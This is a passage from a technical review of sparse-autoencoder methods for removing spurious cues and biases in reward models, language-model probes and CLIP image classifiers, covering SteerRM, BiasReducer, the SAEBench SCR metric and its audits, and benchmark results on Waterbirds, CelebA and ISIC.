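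Both approaches generally worked better than steering the activations or editing the prompts, and they usually reduced general accuracy only slightly. Linear probes tended to respond to formatting in general, so filtering out one formatting habit also reduced the others. SAE latents were more selective but reduced formatting less overall. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that an SAE may represent bold text with different latents in different contexts, so a repair that uses only some of them is incomplete.

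In this study, a data-side repair can use the SAE to choose which tokens to leave out. A text search can also find bold text or emoji, and the researchers used one to measure their results, but they don't list it among the detectors they compared for the repair.

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, was harder to change. Raising λ lowered it only to about its level before preference training, and large values reduced general accuracy. The model was already sycophantic before that training, and correcting what a model learns from a dataset doesn't necessarily remove what it learned earlier. The preference data also contained few clear examples of sycophancy.

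### Removing latents from reward models

Developers train a reward model to score answers, then use its scores to train other models. If it gives higher scores to long or well-formatted answers, the models trained on those scores may learn to produce them. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a preference for Markdown, the markup that produces headings and bold text. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown and one without, and selected the ten SAE latents that responded most strongly and consistently to the difference. They then set these latents to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

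In the RM-Bench benchmark, the reward model chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answer is better formatted on the easy split, the incorrect answer is better formatted on the hard split, and both have the same formatting on the normal split. The table shows accuracy averaged over six reward models.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
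| Subtracting the mean difference | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 |
| SteerRM | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |

SteerRM narrowed the gap between the easy and hard splits from 41.9 points to 29.5, leaving about 70% of it. Accuracy on the normal split hardly changed. In a smaller test, polite phrases in the wrong answers lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and the same procedure raised it to 66.0%. That test had only 200 questions, so the original drop was nine answers.

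Sun and colleagues conclude from the middle row that a sparse decomposition is necessary, but their baseline is weak. It subtracts the same vector from every answer, formatted or not, which leaves the difference between two answers at that layer unchanged. The low accuracy suggests that the shift disrupted later layers, but it doesn't show that projecting out the direction would fail.

Deleting the Markdown before scoring the answer would be simpler and would remove the preference completely, but it would also remove formatting that makes an answer clearer. The study tests neither this nor retraining a reward model on the 500 pairs.

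Projection works for some biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used projection to remove difference-of-means directions from the final activations of five reward models. This reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and answer position, without a significant loss of general accuracy. It didn't work well for sycophancy or preferences for a particular language model's writing style. The method uses no SAE, so length bias alone is not a good reason to train one.

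Developers had curated the training data for some of these models to avoid a preference for long answers, but several of the models ended up preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a similar problem with length-balanced data, which lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled errors on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Fein and colleagues also argue that length penalties fitted across all prompts may not help when a reward model chooses between answers to the same prompt.

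*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with retraining. The method trains an SAE-like network on answers rewritten to change one property at a time, and requires particular latents to represent named properties, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. It then adjusts the weights of the reward model's linear head so that the head depends less on the directions associated with these latents.

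BiasReducer raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard split by an average of 8.3 points across five reward models. Fine-tuning on rewritten pairs raised it by 2.0 points, and RRM, an earlier retraining method, raised it by 4.2. BiasReducer also beat RRM by 13.2 points on a set of human preferences in which style conflicts with the preferred answer, and by 2.3 points on a third benchmark. The comparison doesn't include a length penalty.

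These gains are good evidence that editing the head can beat retraining on similar data, but a model can also score well on tests where style points to the wrong answer by overcorrecting for style. In the SteerRM study, subtracting the mean difference gave one reward model 81.5% accuracy on the hard split, but its overall accuracy fell to 52.1%. BiasReducer reduces this risk by limiting the loss of accuracy on separate preference data when it chooses the strength of each edit.

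Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that a reward model corrected for length may rely more on sycophancy or expressed confidence, because these properties tend to occur together. This resembles the Whac-a-Mole effect in image classifiers. It is especially concerning for linear edits if they can remove length bias but not sycophancy.

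## What does the spurious correlation removal score measure, and can it be trusted?

The spurious correlation removal (SCR) score measures how much accuracy a biased probe regains when a program ablates the latents most closely linked to the cue. It automates the test used for SHIFT, which covered one pair of professions and required a person to read every selected latent. Comparing hundreds of SAEs that way would take far too long. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the score in their 2024 paper on concept erasure. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) then made it one of eight metrics in a suite that has become the standard way to evaluate SAEs.

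The spurious correlation removal (SCR) score is used to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs), rather than methods for removing spurious cues. A low score could mean that a particular SAE separates the cue badly, that ablation is a weak method in general, or that the score itself is misleading.

### How SAEBench computes the score

For professors and nurses, the calculation has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict profession, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. This is the biased probe.
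2. Train a second linear probe to predict gender.
3. Rank the SAE's latents by how much they contribute to the gender probe.
4. Zero-ablate the top N latents and keep the SAE's error term.
5. Measure how often the biased probe gets the profession right on a balanced test set, before and after the ablation.

The score is the gain in accuracy as a share of the gap to the oracle:

SCR = (A_ablated − A_base) ÷ (A_oracle − A_base)

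Here A_base and A_ablated are the biased probe's accuracies before and after the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended label. If accuracy is 60% before ablation, 75% after it and 90% for the oracle, SCR is (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.5. A score of 1 means ablation raises accuracy to the oracle's level, and a negative score means ablation lowers the biased probe's accuracy.

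A latent's contribution in step 3 is

(w·d) × (average activation for women − average activation for men)

where w is the gender probe's weights and d is the latent's direction. Suppose a latent that responds to "she" has w·d = 0.5 and average activations of 2.0 for women and 0.2 for men. Its contribution is 0.9. Another latent might have a larger w·d of 1.5 but be almost equally active for both, at 3.0 and 2.9. It contributes only 0.15. SCR ranks latents by the absolute size of this number, so latents that respond to men count too.

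SAEBench runs the test with several values of N between 5 and 500. The suite can reuse stored activations, so SCR takes about six minutes per SAE on one graphics card, after 22 minutes of setup.

### The score needs labels that SHIFT does without

Step 2 needs labelled examples that separate the cue from the intended signal, and SHIFT is meant for cases where no such examples exist. A gender probe trained on the biased set would be the same as the biased probe, so the gender probe has to be trained on data in which gender and profession vary separately.

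With that data, someone could also use LEACE to erase gender directly. Someone who also had the profession labels could train the oracle, which would need no repair. This doesn't matter for grading SAEs, but it means a high SCR score isn't evidence that ablation works in the situation SHIFT was built for.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version closer to SHIFT. It ranks latents by their contribution to the biased probe, and a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) then judges which are related to the intended label and should stay. After some tuning of the instructions, its ratings agreed moderately well with human ratings. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81 across SAEs, so SAEBench leaves the language model out to save money and avoid its biases.

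The simpler version is the same as the "feature skyline" in the SHIFT experiment, which also selected latents by how much they helped to predict gender. This method tests whether the SAE separates the cue, but not whether anyone could recognise the right latents by reading them.

### The eight class pairs

SCR averages the results for eight pairs of classes from two datasets.

| Dataset | Intended label | Cue | Pairs |
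|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Profession | Gender | Professor / nurse; architect / journalist; surgeon / psychologist; attorney / teacher |
| Amazon Reviews | Product category | Positive or negative review | Electronics / software; books / music on CD and vinyl; toys and games / industrial and scientific goods; office products / pet supplies |

The Amazon pairs are the harder task on which Marks suggested comparing SHIFT with word deletion.

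The bias in these probes depends a good deal on how researchers train them. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues found that probes on Gemma-2-2B mostly relied on profession. On the balanced professor and nurse data, the biased probe's answers matched the profession 86% of the time and the gender 64% of the time. When they trained with large batches, the probe hardly used gender, so they switched to small batches to get it to learn both signals.

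Even then, they had to reverse the task on Gemma to see clear differences between SAEs. They ablated the profession latents and measured how accurately the probe then predicted gender. With the best SAE, accuracy rose from 64% to 83%. This is a reasonable test of whether an SAE separates two concepts, but nobody would want the resulting classifier. The *SAEBench* paper names gender and sentiment as the cues and doesn't mention a reversal.

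SAEBench also includes a related score, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which needs no biased data. It trains one probe for each of several classes, such as five professions, and ablates the latents that matter most for one class. The score is the drop in accuracy for that class's probe minus the average drop for the other probes. If accuracy drops by 25 points for the dentist probe and by an average of 3 points for the others, the score for dentists is 0.22.

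### SHIFT's results on the same scale

The average accuracies in the SHIFT experiment can be converted to the SCR scale. For SHIFT on Pythia, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Random ablation | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Neuron skyline | 0.44 | −0.10 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| SHIFT | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Feature skyline | 0.86 | 0.48 |
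| SHIFT with retraining | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The next table shows SCR scores for two public SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's collection for its Gemma models. Both use activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The scores are averages over five runs, taken from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of SAEBench by one of the suite's authors.

| Latents ablated (N) | SAE with 16,000 latents | SAE with 65,000 latents |
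|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.114 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 |

SHIFT ablated 43 latents on Gemma, so N = 50 is a fairer setting for comparison with SHIFT than N = 10, which Chanin treats as standard. At N = 50, the two SAEs score 0.35 and 0.41, between SHIFT's 0.30 and the feature skyline's 0.48. At N = 10, the larger SAE scores only 0.174, which would correspond to a rise in average accuracy from 67.7% to about 72.5% in the SHIFT experiment on Gemma. Even at N = 50, the comparison is rough because SCR averages over eight pairs and uses a single SAE, while SHIFT could choose latents from many places in the model.

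The bigger difference is that SCR never retrains the probe. When Marks and colleagues retrained the head on the same biased data, SHIFT's result on Gemma rose from 0.30 to 1.00. SCR therefore measures the weaker version of the repair, the one without retraining.

### How complete removal can score zero

The toy classifier we used to explain why SHIFT needs retraining also illustrates a problem with SCR. The classifier predicts "nurse" when 3F + N − 2 > 0, where F is 1 for a woman and N is 1 if the text mentions nursing. An SAE might let us remove all of F, or only half of it. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on four equally sized groups, on which an oracle would score 100%.

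| F after ablation | Male professors | Female nurses | Male nurses | Female professors | Average accuracy | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 50% | 0 |
| Halved | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | 75% | 0.5 |
| Removed | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 50% | 0 |

Removing gender completely scores the same as doing nothing, because the threshold is then too high and the classifier labels everyone a professor. Halving F happens to work better with the old threshold. Retraining would change the ranking, because it would correct the threshold when F is gone but would let the head use gender again when half of F is left.

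The example shows that SCR can score an SAE that removes part of the cue higher than one that removes all of it. Real probes have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, though, and the threshold won't always be off by this much.

### What SAEBench found

Karvonen and colleagues used SAEBench to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, each with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka design had the best SCR scores when about 40 to 200 latents were active at a time, which is close to the usual range. It also led on four of the other seven metrics, but it reconstructed the activations slightly less well than some other designs.

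A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct a model's activations at several sizes at once. In one version, the first 2,048 latents must do this on their own, and so must the first 8,192 and the full set of 32,768. This encourages the early latents to represent general concepts and the later ones to represent details.

For most other designs, SCR got worse as the SAEs got wider. Karvonen and colleagues suspect two causes:

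- **Splitting.** A wide SAE may replace one general latent for "female" with separate latents for pronouns, names and family words. Ablating a fixed number of latents then removes less of the cue.
- **Absorption.** If a latent for "actress" also carries the female direction, the general latent no longer has to be active on that word. Ablating the general latent then leaves gender in place wherever "actress" appears.

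The results for the two Gemma Scope SAEs fit the first explanation fairly well. The smaller SAE scores clearly higher up to N = 50, and the larger one scores slightly higher at 100 and 500, where splitting should matter less. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that several designs still scored worse as width increased, even at larger values of N, so a limit on the number of ablated latents can't be the whole reason.

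Matryoshka's advantage didn't appear on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues think small models represent concepts such as professions less reliably, which makes the test less informative.

The baseline in these comparisons treats each principal component of the activations as a latent, but there is little reason to expect a single component to match gender or sentiment. SAEBench doesn't run group DRO, JTT, LEACE or difference of means on the SCR tasks, so its results can show that one SAE isolates a cue better than another, but not that any SAE removes it better than a simpler method.

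### How much the score varies between runs

Chanin audited SCR by measuring its noise, tracking it during training, and comparing it with the true quality of SAEs on artificial data.

To measure the noise, Chanin scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 4.4% of the average score at N = 10 and 6.2% at N = 500. The most stable metric in the audit, a probing test that uses 113 datasets compared with SCR's two, varied by only 0.2%.

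If a researcher runs SCR once on each of two SAEs, the scores have to differ by about 0.03 at N = 10, or 0.09 at N = 500, before the difference is reliable. One run per SAE is therefore enough to detect large differences, such as the 0.11 gap between the two Gemma Scope SAEs at N = 10. But researchers often want to compare small design changes, which produce smaller gaps.

The randomness of SAE training adds more noise. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three random seeds each and tracked their scores during training. At N = 10, only 9% of the variation in SCR came from differences in design, and the rest came from the training seed and fluctuations between snapshots. A different design scored highest with each seed, though this would happen 38% of the time by chance. Several other SAEBench metrics did about as badly on these similar SAEs.

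### Do scores rise or fall during training?

An SAE should usually get better with training, and a good metric should show this. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues reported that SCR scores rose on average over 200 million training tokens, and that SAEs reached about 85% of their final score after the first 20 million. That December, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported the same average rise for the suite's metrics when they announced SAEBench's beta version.

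Chanin trained four SAEs for much longer, on 1.5 billion tokens each, and got a different result. Two were Matryoshka SAEs and two used BatchTopK, a common design that keeps only the largest activations in each batch. The table shows the average change in SCR per billion tokens for three of the four, excluding the first 100 million tokens.

| SAE | N = 10 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
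| BatchTopK, 50 active latents | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.083 | −0.038 |
| BatchTopK, 100 active latents | −0.033 | −0.066 | −0.103 | −0.060 |
| Matryoshka, 50 active latents | +0.005 | −0.025 | −0.046 | −0.066 |

At N = 10, the first SAE's score fell by about 0.09 over the rest of its training, three times the difference that Chanin considers reliable for single runs. At N = 50 and above, scores fell for all four SAEs.

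The two findings are compatible. The early studies included untrained SAEs and stopped training at 200 million tokens, while Chanin's slopes cover 100 million to 1.5 billion tokens. SCR probably rises steeply at first, as the SAE learns its main directions, and then slowly falls. The studies also differ in the layer, the SAE designs and how they select latents, so training length may not be the only reason their results differ.

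Chanin takes the decline as evidence that SCR responds to something other than quality. At small N, another possible explanation is absorption. Karvonen and colleagues noted in their 2024 announcement that absorption increases with training time, so a longer-trained SAE may spread gender over more latents. In that case SCR should fall, even if the SAE improved in other ways. The nearly flat Matryoshka score at N = 10 fits this explanation, because Matryoshka SAEs suffer less from absorption. The explanation works less well at N = 500, because spreading the cue over a few more latents should matter much less when that many are ablated.

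### Testing the score on artificial data

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so we can't check directly whether a better SAE gets a better SCR score. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by building artificial activations from known features. Each feature is one of 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space. For each example, a program selects a few dozen features, gives each one a strength and adds up their directions, scaled by those strengths. Many features form trees, so a specific feature ("dog") can be active only when its parent ("animal") is.

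They can then measure an SAE's true quality. One way is to pair each of the SAE's directions with a different true direction, choosing the pairs to be as similar as possible overall, and average their cosine similarities. An SAE that recovers the true directions exactly scores 1.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these activations and built SCR tasks from pairs of features, with one as the intended signal and the other as the cue. The next table shows the rank correlation between SCR and true quality. The correlation is +1 if both measures rank the SAEs in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

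| Latents ablated (N) | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 |
| 50 | −0.31 |
| 100 | −0.15 |
| 500 | −0.64 |

Better SAEs tend to score higher when N = 10 latents are ablated, but lower when N = 500 are. A likely reason is that a good SAE keeps the cue in very few latents, so most of the 500 ablated latents carry something else, possibly including the intended signal. In a poor SAE, more of the intended signal may be in the error term, which ablation doesn't change.

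Chanin also built a perfect SAE by giving it the 4,096 most common true directions and their exact activations. At N = 10, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The fixed N could again explain the low score, since one latent holds the whole cue and ablating nine others can only do harm. The threshold problem in the toy example could also explain it, because a perfect SAE removes the cue completely. Retraining the probe after the ablation would help separate these explanations.

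Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the artificial data, and the correlation at N = 10 ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. This is weak evidence against SCR because each variant had only five trained SAEs and one random seed, so a small change in the scores could change the correlation a lot. The correlation for the ordinary probing test that Chanin recommends ranged from 0.00 to 1.00 on the same variants. He attributes the 0.00 to an unusual relationship between sparsity and quality in that variant, but SCR's low value could have a similar cause.

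The evidence against SCR is therefore much stronger at large N than at N = 10. On the main set of 35 SAEs, SCR's correlation at N = 10 is +0.65, which is within the range for ordinary probing (+0.49 to +0.87). TPP did worse at N = 10: its correlation was close to zero, and its scores varied by 39% between runs.

The artificial data also support SAEBench's main result. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best, despite reconstructing their inputs poorly. So SCR seems to have ranked the leading design correctly, even though it can't reliably rank similar SAEs.

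### Comparisons with partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs need to learn meaningful features to do well on common metrics. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when each latent is active are random and never change, apart from its threshold.
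- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can change, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point.

The table shows averages over three seeds for one SAE design. In the causal editing test, a program replaces latent values to change one fact about a city or person, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts.

| SAE | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
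|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.728 |

The table gives the starting weights that Korznikov and colleagues used for the two frozen versions in their main results. They conclude that these metrics can't show whether an SAE has learned meaningful features. The probing result supports this conclusion, because random directions come within three points of trained ones. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

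The causal editing result is less convincing. Only the soft-frozen version matched the trained SAE, and its directions aren't very random. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the 0.8 limit leaves a lot of room for learning. With completely random directions, the score dropped from 0.72 to 0.55. Across all the layers and models tested, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 20 of 30 causal editing comparisons.

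These tests cover other metrics, but Chanin ran a similar check that included SCR. One control was a completely random SAE with the same number of active latents. The other was a trained SAE with its directions shuffled, so each latent was active at the right time but had the wrong direction.

| SAE | Probing with five latents | SCR at N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.208 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.857 | −0.002 |
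| Random | 0.744 | −0.002 |

Probing couldn't detect the shuffled directions because it uses only the latents' activations. SCR fell to zero for both controls. Chanin's comment that the declining scores make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one applies to N = 500, but at N = 10 the random SAE removed no bias. The trained SAE scores 0.208 here, compared with 0.287 in the full test, because Chanin used only the four Bias in Bios pairs for this check.

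Running SCR on the frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues would be a harder test, because the rest of each SAE can still adapt to its random parts.

### Bad rankings and failed repairs

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs. The case against SCR is strong at N = 50 or more, because scores fall during training and are inversely related to true quality on the main artificial dataset. At N = 10, SCR can still be used to distinguish a working SAE from a broken one and may detect large differences between designs. But it is unreliable for measuring small improvements, which are what most new SAE designs offer.

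These findings don't show that ablating latents fails to remove bias. The audit compares SAEs with one another, and a metric can rank the SAEs badly even if ablation works with all of them. In Chanin's own data, ablating between 5 and 500 latents of the two Gemma Scope SAEs closed 11% to 41% of the gap to the oracle without retraining. SHIFT's near-oracle results don't depend on SCR, because Marks and colleagues measured accuracy directly on balanced data.

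The audit doesn't support using ablation to remove bias either. SCR doesn't retrain the classifier after ablation or compare ablation with other methods, so we can't tell from its scores how much bias would remain in a finished classifier or whether LEACE would have removed more. SAEBench already has the activations and cue labels for all eight pairs, so SCR could test both by adding LEACE and retraining the probe on the biased data after each method.

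## How do sparse-autoencoder repairs fare on image benchmarks?

Group DRO and JTT have published scores on Waterbirds and CelebA, so these datasets are a natural choice for comparing them with SAE repairs. At least four studies from 2025 and 2026 test an SAE repair on one or both datasets. None of them tests group DRO or JTT, and only one tests DFR, so most comparisons have to use results from different networks.

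Three of the four studies repair CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images from the web and their captions. One network turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector in the same space. CLIP can therefore do "zero-shot" classification, which needs no labelled training images. To classify a bird, we compare its image vector with the vectors for two texts, such as "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", and choose the text whose vector is closer. Zero-shot CLIP has never been trained on Waterbirds, but it does badly on the worst group, presumably because waterbirds on the web usually appear near water too.

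### Choosing latents with group labels

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on each layer of a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32. Their repair has four steps:

1. Split the training images into those with the cue and those without it.
2. Keep the latents whose average activation is higher on images with the cue, by at least a threshold τ.
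3. Zero-ablate these latents and measure accuracy on the validation data.
4. Repeat this for many values of τ and choose the best.

They chose τ in two ways. The strict version maximizes overall and worst-group accuracy together. The relaxed version prioritizes worst-group accuracy and allows accuracy in the other groups to drop by up to 4%. The table shows the results for the best layer in each case. The last row shows the relaxed version applied to CLIP's own neurons.

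| Repair | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 22.4 |
| SAE latents, strict | 93.6 | 81.1 | 69.0 | 24.6 |
| SAE latents, relaxed | 94.7 | 86.7 | 70.1 | 36.6 |
| Neurons, relaxed | 93.5 | 80.6 | 68.8 | 22.4 |

The CelebA classifier here predicts gender, and blond hair is the cue. This reverses the usual task, so these scores can't be compared with other CelebA results. In the study's main table, the strict repair's 72.0% average on Waterbirds comes from a different SAE than the 24.6% beside it.

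Ablating random latents hardly changed the worst-group scores, so the choice of latents mattered. Latents also worked better than neurons, as in the SHIFT experiment. But the CelebA gains are small in absolute terms. The worst-group scores are all multiples of 1/180, which suggests a group of 180 images. If so, the strict repair gained six correct images and the relaxed repair gained sixteen. These are the best results from twelve layers and up to five kinds of SAE, so they probably overstate what a new user would get.

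The first step of this repair requires a cue label for every training image, and choosing the layer and threshold by worst-group accuracy requires group labels for the validation data.

In the relaxed results on Waterbirds, ablation at layer 9 gave an average accuracy of 70.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 22.7%, while ablation at layer 5 gave 70.1% and 36.6%. Someone without cue labels would have seen only the nearly equal averages and had no reason to prefer layer 5.

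In total, the repair needs about the same labels as group DRO. Someone who has them could also train a new classifier on CLIP's image vectors. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports 88.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds for AFR, a method that retrains the last layer with more weight on examples the first model gets wrong. That result uses a different CLIP model, but the gap to 36.6% is large, at about 52 points.

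### Naming the cue instead of labelling it

Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid labelled images altogether. Their method, DIAL, asks the user to describe the cue in words, such as "male" and "female" for CelebA:

1. Use CLIP's zero-shot answers to guess which images show the cue.
2. Score each latent by multiplying two numbers: how much more active it is on those images than on the rest, and the cosine similarity between its direction and the text vector for the cue. Keep the latents with the largest scores.
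3. Look for suspect images, where CLIP's answer may depend on the cue. An image is suspect if its vector lies closer to the centre of another predicted class than to its own, or if its nearest neighbours mostly have a different predicted class.
4. Remove the directions of the chosen latents from the suspect images' vectors.

The score in step 2 is an adaptation of the one in SCR, with a text vector in place of the weights of a cue probe. Step 4 uses projection:

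*e′ = e − λPe*

Here *e* is the image vector, *Pe* is the part of it that lies in the space spanned by the chosen directions, and λ sets how much of that part to remove. Zero-ablation subtracts only what the chosen latents contribute, while projection also removes what other latents contribute along the same directions. Yalavarthi and colleagues found that projection worked much better.

A search chooses λ and the other settings so that the repaired vectors of suspect images are about equally similar to the texts for the two cue values. This needs no labelled images either. But the researchers used different search ranges for different datasets and backbones, so some knowledge of what works may have influenced the results. (A backbone is the pretrained network that supplies the vectors.)

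On Waterbirds, DIAL raised worst-group accuracy from 41.4% to 52.8% with ViT-B/32 and from 31.9% to 68.7% with a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14. On the usual CelebA task, predicting hair colour, it raised worst-group accuracy from 78.9% to 83.5% with the smaller model and from 73.4% to 85.2% with the larger one. Average accuracy improved in three of the four cases and fell by about one percentage point in the other.

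A variant called DIAL+ doesn't need the user to name the cue. It looks for latents whose ablation changes CLIP's answer and keeps those that do so most often in suspect images. DIAL+ worked about as well as DIAL on CelebA with both models and on Waterbirds with the larger one. With the smaller model, the Waterbirds score rose only from 41.4% to 42.3%.

DIAL helped much more on skin photographs than on chest X-rays. In ISIC, a collection of skin photographs, coloured patches beside a tumour are a cue that it is benign. DIAL raised worst-group accuracy there from 42.2% to 68.4%. On chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, worst-group accuracy rose from 44.8% to 48.3%, but these figures equal 13/29 and 14/29, so the gain may come from a single image.

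The SAE's contribution is less clear. Ideal Words, which changes only the text, averages the vectors of prompts that combine a class with each cue value. On Waterbirds, it scored 60.3% with the smaller model, above DIAL's 52.8%, and 64.2% with the larger one, below DIAL's 68.7%. TIE shifts the image vectors along directions taken from text, and uses cue labels and extra data. It scored higher than DIAL with both models (71.4% and 78.8%).

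Much of DIAL's advantage with the larger model seems to come from editing only the suspect images. When Yalavarthi and colleagues removed the directions from every image instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 51.6%, lower than with Ideal Words. They didn't test removing a simple text direction from only the suspect images, a comparison that would show whether step 4 needs an SAE.

The worst-group score on Waterbirds also depended on the type of SAE. It was 68.7% with a Matryoshka SAE, 56.0% with JumpReLU (which learns an activation threshold for each latent) and 41.5% with BatchTopK. On CelebA, all three were within a point of one another. Matryoshka SAEs also did best in SAEBench, which tests SAEs on language models, so their advantage in separating cues may extend to image models.

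### When ablation removes too much

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, found latents that severely mixed the cue with the intended signal in CLIP ViT-B/16 on CelebA. They used gender labels to choose the 16 latents whose activations differed most between men and women, then ablated them. They measured worst-group ROC-AUC, which is how well a classifier ranks blond people above others, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing.

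Ablation reduced this score from 0.755 to 0.528, so the classifier could hardly recognise hair colour in the worst group. Bărbălau and colleagues suggest that the latents represent "human and male" and "human and female" rather than just "male" and "female", so removing them would also remove general human features, such as hair.

A simplified example shows how to avoid this. Let *h* be the shared human direction and *m* the gender direction, and suppose the two latents have directions *h + m* and *h − m*. Removing both directions removes *h* as well as *m*. But their difference is

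(*h + m*) − (*h − m*) = 2*m*

so projecting out only the difference removes gender and leaves the human features in place. The study's method, S&P TopK, does something similar with all 16 latents. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender from their activations (before the SAE's threshold) and uses the classifier's weights to combine the encoder directions, which determine when each latent is active, into one. Projecting out this direction left the worst-group score almost unchanged at 0.752.

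The repair therefore avoided damage but didn't improve performance on the worst group. It did improve the gender balance of image searches, measured by how far the shares of men and women in the top 500 results differed from their shares in the whole dataset. This difference fell from 0.114 to 0.079, whereas projecting out an ordinary linear probe's direction increased it to 0.146.

That last comparison is evidence for the SAE, since both methods use the same gender labels and remove one direction. Only S&P TopK has to build its direction from 16 chosen latents, which may stop it from using other properties that happen to correlate with gender. However, an earlier method that edits only the search text reached 0.071 without an SAE.

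### Muting latents with a few labelled images

*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (ESANN, April 2026) gives the most direct comparison with data-side repairs. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary image networks, ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet, rather than CLIP, on Waterbirds and ISIC, then trained an SAE on the activations just before the last layer.

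The repair computes the correlation between each latent's activation and the presence of the cue in a small set of labelled images. It then "mutes" the 1% of latents with the highest correlations by setting them to zero, and passes the SAE's reconstruction to the original last layer without changing the classifier.

Ahsan and colleagues compared this with DFR and group subsampling, which trains on an equal number of images from each group. All three methods had the same labelled images and started from the same networks. The table shows worst-group accuracy with 25 and 200 labelled images per group.

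| Dataset and network | No repair | DFR, 25 | Subsampling, 25 | Muting, 25 | DFR, 200 | Subsampling, 200 | Muting, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9 | 78.4 | 59.0 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 76.2 | 83.6 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 58.4 | 53.1 | 41.2 | 57.0 | 72.1 | 50.3 |
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5 | 20.6 | 27.7 | 74.9 | 73.0 | 58.1 | 74.8 |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6 | 47.0 | 45.2 | 52.8 | 66.1 | 66.5 | 58.9 |

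With 25 labels per group, muting performed best in three of the four cases. With 200 labels per group, it roughly matched DFR on ResNet-50. On AlexNet it was clearly behind both alternatives, except that it trailed DFR by less on Waterbirds.

This pattern probably comes from how each method uses labels. DFR has to learn a weight for every activation, about 2,000 in ResNet-50, and 25 images per group are very few for that. On ISIC it did worse than no repair. Muting uses the labels only to rank latents, and keeps a last layer that was trained on the full training set. A few images may be enough to rank the latents well, in which case more images would add little. On ResNet-50, muting did almost as well with 25 labels per group as with 200.

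The size of its lead is uncertain because the test set has only 100 images per group, so the five-point lead over DFR on Waterbirds amounts to about five images. The reported error bars cover only differences between random seeds, not the choice of test images.

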